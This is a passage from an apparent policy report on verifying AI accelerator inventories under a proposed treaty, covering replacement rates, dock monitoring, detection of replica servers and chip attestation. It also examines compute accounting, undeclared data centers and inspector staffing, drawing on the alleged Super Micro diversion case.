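Six replacements are too few to estimate a replacement rate precisely. With only two H100s replaced, the true rate for that chip could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also busy only 41–51% of the time on average, and a hall that trains models day and night might wear out its chips faster.

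*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a similar rate for much older hardware. In one year, a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs had 58 incidents, of which eight required a new part. The replaced parts were five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU, or 0.8% of the cluster's GPUs. The CPU failures matter here because each CPU in a GB300 tray shares a board with two GPUs, so when a CPU fails, two working GPUs may have to leave the hall with it.

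Higher figures often count interruptions, most of which don't lead to a part leaving the building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's figure of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the yearly number of interruptions is about 10% of the number of GPUs. According to the paper's table of causes, only about 32% of the interruptions came from the GPUs themselves or their memory. Even if every one of those had led to a replacement, the replacement rate would have been about 3.3% a year.

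Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has data on a newer chip, the B200, which belongs to the same family as the accelerators in a GB300. A cluster of 504 B200s had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of the failures produced a GPU error code, and the standard remedy for each code was a restart or a reset.

Some evidence points the other way. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2–5% of hardware failed each month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If compute trays failed at that rate and every failed tray was sent out, 108 to 270 trays would leave the example hall each month. Warranty Week (2026) calculates that NVIDIA's warranty claims rose from 0.17% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. These figures measure the value of claims rather than the number of chips returned, but they don't suggest that returns are falling.

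Monitors might reasonably plan for 100 to 700 failed accelerators a year, plus any working ones that leave the hall on the same boards. They also need a plan for recalls, because a defect in one production batch could send hundreds of trays through the dock in a week. The study of 14,344 GPU locations excluded such replacements.

The limit of 16 needs adjusting too, because it refers to H100s. An accelerator in a GB300 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁵ for an H100, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The whole hall has about 54,000 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100-equivalents equal 6.4 GB300 accelerators, so the seventh exceeds the limit. The draft treaty also limits memory, and since a GB300 accelerator has about 3.6 times as much as an H100, the fifth exceeds that limit. Two stolen trays would exceed both limits.

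| Replacement rate | Departures a year | 16 accelerators as a share | 7 accelerators as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (assumed) | 2,160 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% (assumed) | 1,080 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.82% (Delta's H100s) | 178 | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.45% (Delta, both chips) | 97 | 16.5% | 7.2% |

The lower failure rates help the monitors because fewer departures and arrivals mean fewer recording errors. At a 1% error rate, 1,080 departures and as many arrivals produce about 22 wrong entries a year, more than enough to hide 16 accelerators. With 97 departures and 97 arrivals, the same rate produces about two wrong entries.

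### The chance of catching a removal

These figures describe the declared traffic. A host that wants to divert accelerators will try to get them past the monitors without any entry, and its chances depend on how it divides them up. If the monitors catch each separate removal with probability q, then the chance that all of s removals escape is

P = (1 − q)^s.

Suppose the checks are fairly poor, with q = 0.2. If the host takes out 16 accelerators one at a time, the monitors have 16 chances to catch one, and the probability that all 16 escape is only about 0.03. If the host puts all 16 in one crate, the monitors have one chance, and the probability rises to 0.8.

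| How 16 accelerators leave | Separate removals | Chance that all escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one crate | 1 | 80% |
| As four trays | 4 | 41% |
| As eight boards | 8 | 17% |
| Singly | 16 | 3% |

With GB300 hardware, the host needs only two trays to exceed the treaty limit. If it takes them out separately, the monitors miss both 64% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the monitors would need a 78% chance of catching each tray.

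So the monitors should check large containers most carefully. These are also the easiest to check. Four trays weigh 116 kilograms, and a monitor who opens every crate should have a detection rate far above 20%. Low detection rates are more likely for a board hidden under a coat or at the bottom of a rubbish bin, but the host would need to get boards past the monitors several times.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so that getting one board through doesn't change the odds for the next. That is often wrong, because a bribed monitor or a blind spot in the scanner would work every time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the host has found a route the monitors never check, and that the average detection rate is still 0.2. The chance that 16 single removals all escape is about 12%, four times what the formula gives. If every removal succeeds or fails for the same reason, it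 is 80%, the same as for one crate. Changing the staff, the equipment and the search routine at unpredictable times makes the checks more independent.

Eventual detection may also come too late. At q = 0.2, a host that keeps removing items one at a time gets an average of four out before the monitors catch one. If the items are trays, that is 16 accelerators, or 40 H100-equivalents. The portal would not have prevented this diversion, though that might be acceptable if getting caught has serious consequences and the host has to return the hardware.

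The monitors could raise q by making their equipment more sensitive, but this would cause more false alarms. If people leave the hall 200 times a day and 1% of the searches produce a false alarm, there would be 730 false alarms a year. If the host tried to smuggle out 16 single accelerators in the same year and kept trying despite the alarms, about three alarms would be real, or one in 230. After hundreds of alarms set off by laptops and steel water bottles, the monitors could easily let a real accelerator through.

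Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, which describes software that predicts GPU failures at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In a test on one kind of memory fault, a very sensitive method found all six failing cases but raised 121 false alarms. Their own method found only two of the six, with one false alarm. ByteDance preferred fewer alarms for everyday use because each one could mean moving work to other machines and inspecting the hardware by hand.

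At the door of a data hall, opening a bag takes a minute and usually shows whether it contains a board, whereas missing a board could have serious consequences. If every search took one minute, checking all 200 departures would take a little over three hours of work a day. Searching everyone would probably be better than searching only those who set off an alarm. That becomes harder when hundreds of construction workers leave at the end of a shift, which is another reason to keep a wall between them and the hall.

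### Leaving failed parts in place

The host could avoid most of the paperwork for repairs by never sending accelerators out. Technicians would switch off a failed tray and leave it in the rack, or move it to a locked cage inside the hall. The dock would then have an output ban, as at Votkinsk. Any departing tray would be a violation, so the monitors would not have to decide whether it was really broken.

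Operators already work around some failures. Salpekar and colleagues describe a system that takes only the affected group of servers offline and lets the others continue training. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use, and its operators often excluded a slow or faulty server from training jobs without removing it. Those spares amount to 5% extra capacity, the same margin that Cui and colleagues estimated a large job would need to stay available 99.9% of the time.

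How much capacity the hall would lose depends on the failure rate. At 0.45% a year, about 2.2% of the accelerators would be dead after five years. If each failure put a whole tray out of use, the hall would lose nearly 9% of its capacity. At the assumed rate of 5% a year, about 23% of the accelerators would be dead after five years, and few operators would accept that. The host might also lose warranty payments if the supplier wanted the failed parts back.

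New trays would complicate the rule. If the host may replace dead accelerators but not remove them, the number in the hall keeps growing, and the monitors have to be sure that those reported dead don't work. Shredding failed parts at the dock would solve this, as would the compromise of keeping them in a sealed cage and shipping them out four times a year. At the Delta rate, each shipment would contain about 24 failed accelerators, and the monitors could examine every board. They would have to be thorough, because a big shipment is also the host's best chance to get many chips out at once.

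### Inventory duties that already exist

Some data centers outside the United States already have to report their stocks of American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, created a special status for trusted foreign data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved data center can receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it has to report to BIS twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the report must include a "record of current inventory of eligible items received", with the dates they arrived and who received them.

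*New BIS License Types* explains how the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule divided the status into a "universal" and a "national" version. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the rule was still on the books in February 2026, and that the government was applying many of the same reporting requirements through individual licenses and agreements. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* still set out what data centers must submit to apply for the status.

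For other buyers, the records are less complete. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS can see from export filings how many chips went to a customer in total (A in the account), but not how many the customer still has (D). Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory duty to more exporters.

An inventory report every six months is a useful start for a baseline, but the operator writes it and no inspector watches the dock. At the Delta rate, about 49 failed accelerators would leave the example hall between reports, and BIS would have to rely on the operator's word for where they went.

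In February 2026, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised something closer to continuous tracking to reassure Washington about the American chips in its data centers. G42 says its system will verify "physical control" of the hardware and show continuously where it is and whether its use is authorized. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that the company plans to build location checks and cryptographic tracking into its infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that the system was a voluntary pilot that could become a model for others (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

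G42's existing compliance system was operational, but the company and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared tracking display, according to an April State Department summary quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Even once the display works, G42 will need a physical record of what leaves through its docks, because an accelerator in a repair crate or a scrap bin can't respond to a location check.

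## Telling real accelerators from replicas at the dock, 2025–2026

The hall's hardware account is reliable only if a tray with the right serial number is the tray it appears to be, and an American criminal case gives reason to doubt that. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers with restricted NVIDIA chips to China. They allege that the men put out thousands of fake servers to hide the missing ones from inspectors.

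### The Super Micro case

The three men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. The prosecutors' account comes from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which states that every fact in it is an allegation.

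Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants filled the buyer's storage sites with non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers. Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

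Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again that December for a U.S. Department of Commerce inspection. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made the buyer seem to have enough data-center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

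Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom they accuse of ordering servers for a company called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes Chang and Shao as fugitives. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it too. The plea settles Sun's guilt on those four counts but doesn't prove every detail of the indictment, and no court has ruled on the charges against the other three.

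### What replicas do to a count

If a hall should hold E trays, and the host has removed m real ones and put in r replicas with valid labels, a count of labels gives

E − m + r.

When r equals m, the records balance. In the example hall, the monthly count showed that a tray of four accelerators was missing, but a single replica would have hidden its absence.

Replicas are harder to hide in a running hall than in a warehouse full of boxes. The 300 racks draw about 40 megawatts and replicas draw nothing, so the power meter would soon reveal a large substitution. But one tray draws at most 7.5 kilowatts, less than 0.02% of the total, and an electric heater could draw the same amount. The host could also keep replicas on the spares shelf or among the trays waiting for repair, where nobody expects them to draw power.

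Monitors at the dock also have to watch for real accelerators leaving disguised as other products. EconoTimes describes a separate case in Houston, where prosecutors allege that people at a warehouse removed NVIDIA's markings from real equipment and relabeled it "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist.

The two tricks call for different checks. Monitors can expose a replica by testing an item that the host says is an accelerator. To find a disguised accelerator, they have to look through everything else that leaves, and the host will not offer an identity test for a crate labeled as power supplies. Opening the crate would usually be enough. If the monitors can't recognize an item inside, the agreement could borrow START's rule and require the host to show that the item is not controlled.

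### Labels and scales

Monitors read a serial number to learn which entry in the list an object is supposed to match. That catches honest mistakes and careless cheating, but someone can move a sticker from one tray to another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and a cryptographic test of a powered-on chip for confirmation. They also want inspectors to examine the stickers for signs of tampering.

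Monitors could make labels harder to transfer by photographing a small patch of each board under magnification when they take the baseline. Tiny flaws in the surface are much harder to copy than a sticker. The photograph would show that a board is the same one they saw before, but not that it was genuine in the first place.

Weighing and measuring a tray takes a minute or two and reveals almost nothing that the manufacturer hasn't published. A GB300 tray should weigh 29 kilograms, so weighing it would expose an empty shell or a tray missing one of its two boards, but not a shell that the host had filled with the right amount of steel.

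### X-rays, and why CargoScan had an easier task

An X-ray image would make that steel-filled shell easy to spot. The host would need a replica with convincing boards inside, most obviously taken from old or broken equipment, since a dead board from the same model could look just like a working one.

The job at Votkinsk was simpler, because inspectors used CargoScan only to tell two known missile types apart by one agreed measurement, which differed by about 28 pixels in the image. At that resolution, a processor package 6 centimeters across would cover only about eight pixels, and a memory stack a centimeter wide would cover one or two. Electronics manufacturers inspect the solder joints under chips with much finer X-ray machines, which could probably show the layout of a board, although the metal cooling plates on top would get in the way.

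The layout still might not reveal how powerful the chip is. The indictment covers NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. A manufacturer can also limit a chip's speed electronically without changing its appearance.

Reference images would also go out of date quickly. CargoScan came into regular use 22 months after the treaty took effect, and the missiles hadn't changed in that time. NVIDIA releases new accelerators about once a year, so a procedure that took as long to agree on could be nearly two generations behind when it was first used.

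The biggest difference from Votkinsk is that a replica server only has to pass inspection, so its maker can copy anything the monitors are known to measure. An SS-20 hidden in an SS-25's canister still had to fly, so the plant could not freely change the length of the missile's second stage.

Avellar and Grunewald do not include X-ray imaging among their ten methods. The case for it here is based on the size of the parts, not on a trial with servers. Before an agreement relied on imaging, the two sides would need a blind test in which operators tried to tell apart working trays, dead trays, older models and good replicas, and to find accelerators packed among other server parts. Until then, imaging is more useful for choosing which boxes to open than for deciding what is in them.

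### Switching the tray on

Monitors could connect a tray to power and cooling at a test bench and time it on a large calculation, since even a replica that looks exactly like an accelerator can't do its work. At full speed, a calculation of 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations would take one GB300 accelerator about 200 seconds and an H100 about 500. Chips run below full speed in practice, so the monitors would set the time limit from tests on a tray that both sides trust.

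Multiplying large matrices would suit this test because the result is easy to check. If the tray returns C as the product of matrices A and B, the monitors can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For n-by-n matrices, this takes roughly n² operations, instead of the n³ that the ordinary method needs for the full product, so the monitors would need only an ordinary computer. A wrong answer could pass one check by luck, but it is very unlikely to pass several. The monitors would also have to disconnect the tray from every network, because a replica could otherwise send the problem to a real accelerator elsewhere.

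The test proves that a tray is at least as fast as the host claims, but it can't rule out that the tray is faster, because the host could slow a chip down or make it appear dead. That matters if the agreement has looser rules for weak or broken hardware. The draft treaty avoids much of this problem by counting broken chips as working ones.

Setting up, starting and testing a liquid-cooled tray might take 30 to 60 minutes. The example hall would send out perhaps 100 to 700 failed accelerators a year, or at most two a day on average, so the monitors would have enough time. Testing all 5,400 installed trays one by one would take thousands of hours.

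### A cryptographic identity in the chip

Monitors can also verify a modern AI chip's identity electronically, a process called attestation. As in a location check, the chip signs a new random number with its secret key. The monitors check the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for. A recording of an old reply would fail because the number is different every time.

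This test takes seconds once the tray is running, and the key can't be moved to another chip with a hair dryer. It is the best quick way to check that a working accelerator is the one on the list. But a replica could contain a radio that forwards the random number to the real chip and returns its answer. Monitors at the dock can prevent this by testing the tray inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. This is an advantage over checking chips from another country.

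Pairing the signature with the timed calculation would also expose a small computer that signed with a stolen key, because it could not calculate fast enough.

The inspecting side also has to trust whoever issued the key. Chinese monitors at an American hall might worry that the US government had persuaded NVIDIA to certify keys for chips that didn't exist, and American monitors would have the same worry about a Chinese manufacturer. The timed calculation helps here too because it doesn't require trusting the manufacturer.

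Failed chips are the most likely to leave the site, but they can't sign anything. If one of the four accelerators in a tray has failed, the other three may still be able to sign. For the fourth, the monitors could compare its board with the magnified photograph. If the chip signed correctly at the baseline and the board still matches, the failed part is probably genuine, though a skilled workshop could have replaced the chip on the board. Without some such check, the host could shred a replica and secretly keep the real accelerator.

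Attestation would make the baseline much faster. The host could disconnect the hall from outside networks for an hour while all 21,600 installed accelerators signed a random number and ran a calculation. The monitors would have to rely on the signatures to detect a small shortfall, because if the calculation left the chips with 5% of their speed to spare, together they could do the work of more than 1,000 missing ones. To hide the shortfall, the host would also need the missing chips' secret keys.

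### Taking a sample apart

A laboratory can remove a chip from its package and compare the silicon under a microscope with a trusted example. This would expose an older chip with new markings, or one altered to fool the electronic tests. The process takes days or weeks and destroys the chip, so monitors could examine only a random sample of chips this way.

Sampling works well against fraud on the scale that prosecutors allege. If all 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit were dummies, opening any one and trying to run it would have exposed the fraud. If a tenth had been fake, 22 random checks would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one. With only two fakes, the auditors would have needed to check about 1,440 servers for the same chance. Sampling doesn't help if the auditor is helping the cheater, as the indictment alleges one auditor did, which is a good reason for the inspecting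 side to draw the sample itself.

Failed boards from the hall are the obvious ones to dissect because the host is already sending them to the shredder. Suppose 97 accelerators fail in a year, the host substitutes replicas for two of them, and the laboratory examines ten at random. The chance of finding at least one replica is about 20%. If this happens every year, the chance rises to about 67% after five years.

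The times in the table are rough estimates for a single compute tray.

| Check | Time | What the inspecting side could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | 30 seconds | Supplier, production batch and perhaps the route of purchase |
| Weight and dimensions | 1–2 minutes | Almost nothing |
| X-ray image | A few minutes | Layout of the boards |
| Timed calculation | 30–60 minutes | Real speed and any data left on the drives |
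| Cryptographic signature | Seconds, once the tray is on | The chip's permanent identity and perhaps its software version |
| Laboratory examination | Days to weeks | Much of the chip's physical design |

### Return requests and cameras

BIS has too few inspectors to visit every foreign data center, so Avellar and Grunewald also look at checks that don't require a visit. They rate random return requests as highly effective, the same as on-site inspections, but describe them as "relatively invasive" rather than "invasive". They rate remote video inspections and guided video walkthroughs as medium in effectiveness.

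An investigation would follow if a requested chip reached the American embassy or trade office late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived. BIS would need a central register of serial numbers, secure storage at each office and staff who can recognize a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend owners replacement chips while it examined theirs.

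The high rating makes sense only if the office checks more than labels. Because BIS returns each chip after checking it, an owner with a single genuine chip could use it to answer repeated requests by putting a new sticker on it each time. If BIS asked for ten chips at once, the owner would need ten genuine ones. Checking a cryptographic signature from the chip would prevent this reuse entirely, provided the chip still worked.

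The deadline of 24 to 48 hours might also give a smuggler time to fetch a chip, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would reduce this risk by requiring owners to use an established shipping company. At a monitored hall, the deadline could be an hour, and anyone bringing in a tray from elsewhere would first have to get it past the monitors.

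Remote video inspections use fixed cameras, while in a video walkthrough an employee carries a camera and follows the auditor's instructions. The main worry with both is a fake feed, which AI can now generate live. As a check, the auditor can ask the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack, and a camera with its own cryptographic certificate can show which device the footage came from. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial camera with suitable certificates but could not confirm that it also embeds the time and place in its footage.

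A video can be authentic and still show a convincing dummy server. A medium rating therefore seems generous for a walkthrough that only films labels, and fairer if the auditor has servers opened. Continuous recording could be more useful than a scheduled tour because it might catch someone making the switch. Surveillance footage is some of the most striking evidence prosecutors have released in the Super Micro case.

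Avellar and Grunewald still rate on-site inspections highly, even though they cite the same case as an example of how to deceive inspectors. In response, they recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the credentials of everyone who claims to represent the company. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

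### What the host would want to hide

At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union worried that the X-rays would reveal the inside of a modern missile motor. A data-center operator has less to fear from an X-ray of a standard NVIDIA tray, because many customers already own that tray. An X-ray could reveal much more if the operator had designed its own accelerators and never sold them.

Most operators worry more about their data than their hardware. The drives in a tray might hold parts of a model or customer files, so the host should remove them before any test. The drives would still have to pass the monitors, who can tell that a drive is not an accelerator without reading its contents. An accelerator's main memory is erased when it loses power. The test bench can start the tray from clean software that both sides have examined.

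The host might also worry that the monitors would tamper with the equipment. If a hostile government had a tray on its own bench for an hour, it could try to change the software stored in the tray's chips, and the operator might never trust that tray again. The host could keep its staff at the bench throughout and reinstall the software afterwards, or scrap the few trays that monitors had tested on arrival. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, scrapping four accelerators of similar value would cost about $124,000.

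Laboratory work is the hardest part to get both countries to accept. American officials would be reluctant to let Chinese specialists dissect a chip that China is barred from buying, and a Chinese chipmaker would be just as wary of an American laboratory. A jointly run laboratory could keep the samples on the host's territory and report only whether a chip matched the reference. Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar idea, called an information barrier, in which a machine takes a sensitive measurement but displays only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to trust the machine, so each would want to take it apart and inspect it before it was used.

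## Where the comparison with a missile plant fails, and the replies

If the monitors at the dock could catch every board hidden under a coat and every convincing replica, their record would be more complete than anything the Americans had at Votkinsk. They could still conclude less from it about compliance, because the INF Treaty banned the missiles themselves, which were what its inspectors were watching for.

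### Breaking the rules without moving anything

An SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been a violation in itself. An operator can break an AI agreement by training a forbidden model on accelerators that never leave their racks, and the dock log would show nothing unusual. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, similarly contrasts AI with chemical weapons, since sarin has no civilian use but the same cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

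The best reply is that nobody can check how chips are used without first knowing where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors verify parts of it, for example by re-running some of the work. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In symbols,

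U = N × t − V,

where N is the number of chips, t the time they were available, V the chip-hours that inspectors have verified, and U the remainder. The hardware account supplies N. If the host has hidden chips in the hall, N is too low and so is U.

But the check on use has to be extremely thorough, because a small error there can matter far more than a small error at the dock. The example hall's 21,600 installed accelerators provide about 15.6 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verified 99% of those hours, the remaining 1% would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations at half of peak speed. That exceeds the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans a training run. To keep a whole year's unexplained work below that limit, inspectors would have to verify 99.94% of the hours. By comparison, 16 stolen H100s would need about two years to reach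 the limit.

Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of research before anyone can rely on them. However, they consider it fairly practical to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external connection that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for training across groups. Inspectors could enforce this by controlling the cables, without seeing the operator's code. But 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months, so this method suits agreements with a much higher limit.

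### Halls that nobody declared

Inspectors could also account perfectly for one hall and still miss a second that the host has kept secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the weakest part of proposed AI agreements. They are fairly confident that inspectors could control the chips in known facilities and track new chips from the factory. Finding existing chips in unknown places becomes much harder as the sites get smaller.

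From above, the main sign of an AI data center is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those on a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

These thresholds apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out". The example hall has about 54,000, so monitors could account for every board in it while the host secretly ran an equally powerful hall elsewhere. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could in principle put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but that it would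 be easier to hide them in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention and technicians could get to the servers.

Electricity records could expose much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They run day and night, unlike most businesses. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, each probably drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with its customers' meter readings and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

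A careful cheater would put the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster. Parshall then calculates how many of these sites inspectors would have to visit at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, assuming that they never miss a cluster at a site they visit.

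| Size of secret training run (operations) | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if small clusters can hide within much larger hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more hiding places. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would need only two clusters, and by the same method inspectors would have to visit about 91,000 sites a year. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Power data could therefore support a ban on very large runs much better than it could support the treaty's limit.

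Parshall's estimates also assume that the meter readings have not been falsified, and they exclude sites that generate their own power. Those are reasonable assumptions for a government policing its own companies. But a government hiding its own project could falsify the readings or install generators. A rival would therefore want its own sensors on the grid, which in the United States alone has about 200,000 local feeder lines.

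Supply-chain tracking limits how many chips a secret hall can obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. That search would be difficult. They cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work.

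The portal helps by stopping declared halls from supplying undeclared ones. Finding the undeclared halls will probably depend on intelligence and informants as well as instruments. Parshall estimates that technicians would have to work on each 16-chip cluster about once a year, so a network of 130 clusters would need one or two of them full-time. The network would also need electricians and building staff, who might notice something strange.

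### Staffing ten sites, or a hundred

Thirty Americans were enough at Votkinsk because there was only one plant to watch. A data center with one dock and one staff entrance would need about as many. Suppose two monitors are always on duty at each. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If they spend a fifth of their time on leave or in training, each post needs 5.25 people. The four posts therefore need 21 people, and the other nine of the thirty could supervise, translate and maintain the equipment.

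Opening the dock only by appointment could reduce staffing. Keeping two people at the staff entrance at all times would take 10.5 monitors, and four or five more could handle shipments and equipment during the day, for a total of about 15. If cameras and seals replaced resident monitors, a team of four might visit each site for three days a month. Those visits would take 144 person-days a year per site, roughly what one traveling inspector could manage. One remote post would also be needed to watch the cameras at ten sites.

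| Arrangement | Monitors per site | 10 sites | 100 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resident monitors at the dock and staff entrance | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Residents at the staff entrance, dock open by appointment | 15 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Cameras and seals, with monthly visits | about 1.5 | 15 | 150 |

These figures cover one country's monitors and would double if the other side watched the same number of sites. They also leave out monitors who are at home between postings. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors worldwide, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Ten sites with resident monitors would need three times as many people, and a hundred sites would need 30 times as many.

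Remote equipment lets the IAEA monitor more facilities with the same staff. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, little more than two per facility, and relies on cameras and seals in between. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in a database of 33 treaties that international organizations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments inspecting each other directly. They recommend continuous remote monitoring for AI, with visits when something looks wrong.

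The staff entrance is the hardest part of a data hall to monitor automatically. A camera can monitor a sealed emergency exit for months, and a scanner can read serial numbers at the dock, but someone has to search the bag when the metal detector goes off. If only the host's guards are there, the side that might be cheating does the search. Foreign monitors could watch by video and order a second search, but they would have to trust that the camera angle hides nothing. That is another reason to keep resident monitors at the largest sites.

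Pay should be less of a problem than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. They note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agreement would need some of those engineers to judge what a model can do or how an operator trained it, but not to open crates. Paying 3,000 monitors $130,000 each would cost $390 million a year, about 0.2% of the value of the hardware in 100 halls like the example, at the 2025 price of an H100.

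### Foreign inspectors outside a company's door

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the episode to show that governments decide for themselves how much uncertainty to accept. Inspectors could tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

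Daley expects the same conflict over AI data centers. Inspectors checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. If the host responds by restricting access, the inspecting side becomes less certain and may ask for more access. Better analysis can worsen the conflict, because a rival can extract more secrets from the same records, including old ones.

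Monitoring from outside avoids much of this, because the people at the dock don't need to see the operator's models, code or customers. But a burst of deliveries in the log would still reveal an upgrade, and the number of failed boards would show how reliable the hardware was. The host could hide some of this by shipping repairs at fixed intervals. The two sides could also keep the list of serial numbers on a jointly inspected computer that reported only discrepancies.

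Daley uses "filterability" for the general requirement that a monitoring system separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host verify what the other side has collected, kept and disclosed. The rules for CargoScan partly met this requirement by letting Soviet staff shield parts of the missile and watch the Americans erase any image that showed too much. Daley doubts that anyone has yet shown how to do the same for AI computing against a hostile state.

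Inspectors would still have to enter the hall for the baseline and any recount. Escorts could take them along an agreed route, with screens switched off and unrelated equipment covered. The inspectors could use cameras and scanners that the host supplied and both sides had examined. These restrictions would not be unusual by the standards of Votkinsk, where the Americans could not leave their compound without an escort.

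Reciprocity gives each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because it can expect the same treatment for its own. There is a precedent for a private host, since Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent almost 13 years outside the Hercules company's plant in Utah. But Hercules made rocket motors for the military, whereas a cloud company has thousands of customers, some of whom might leave if a rival government had inspectors stationed at its data centers.

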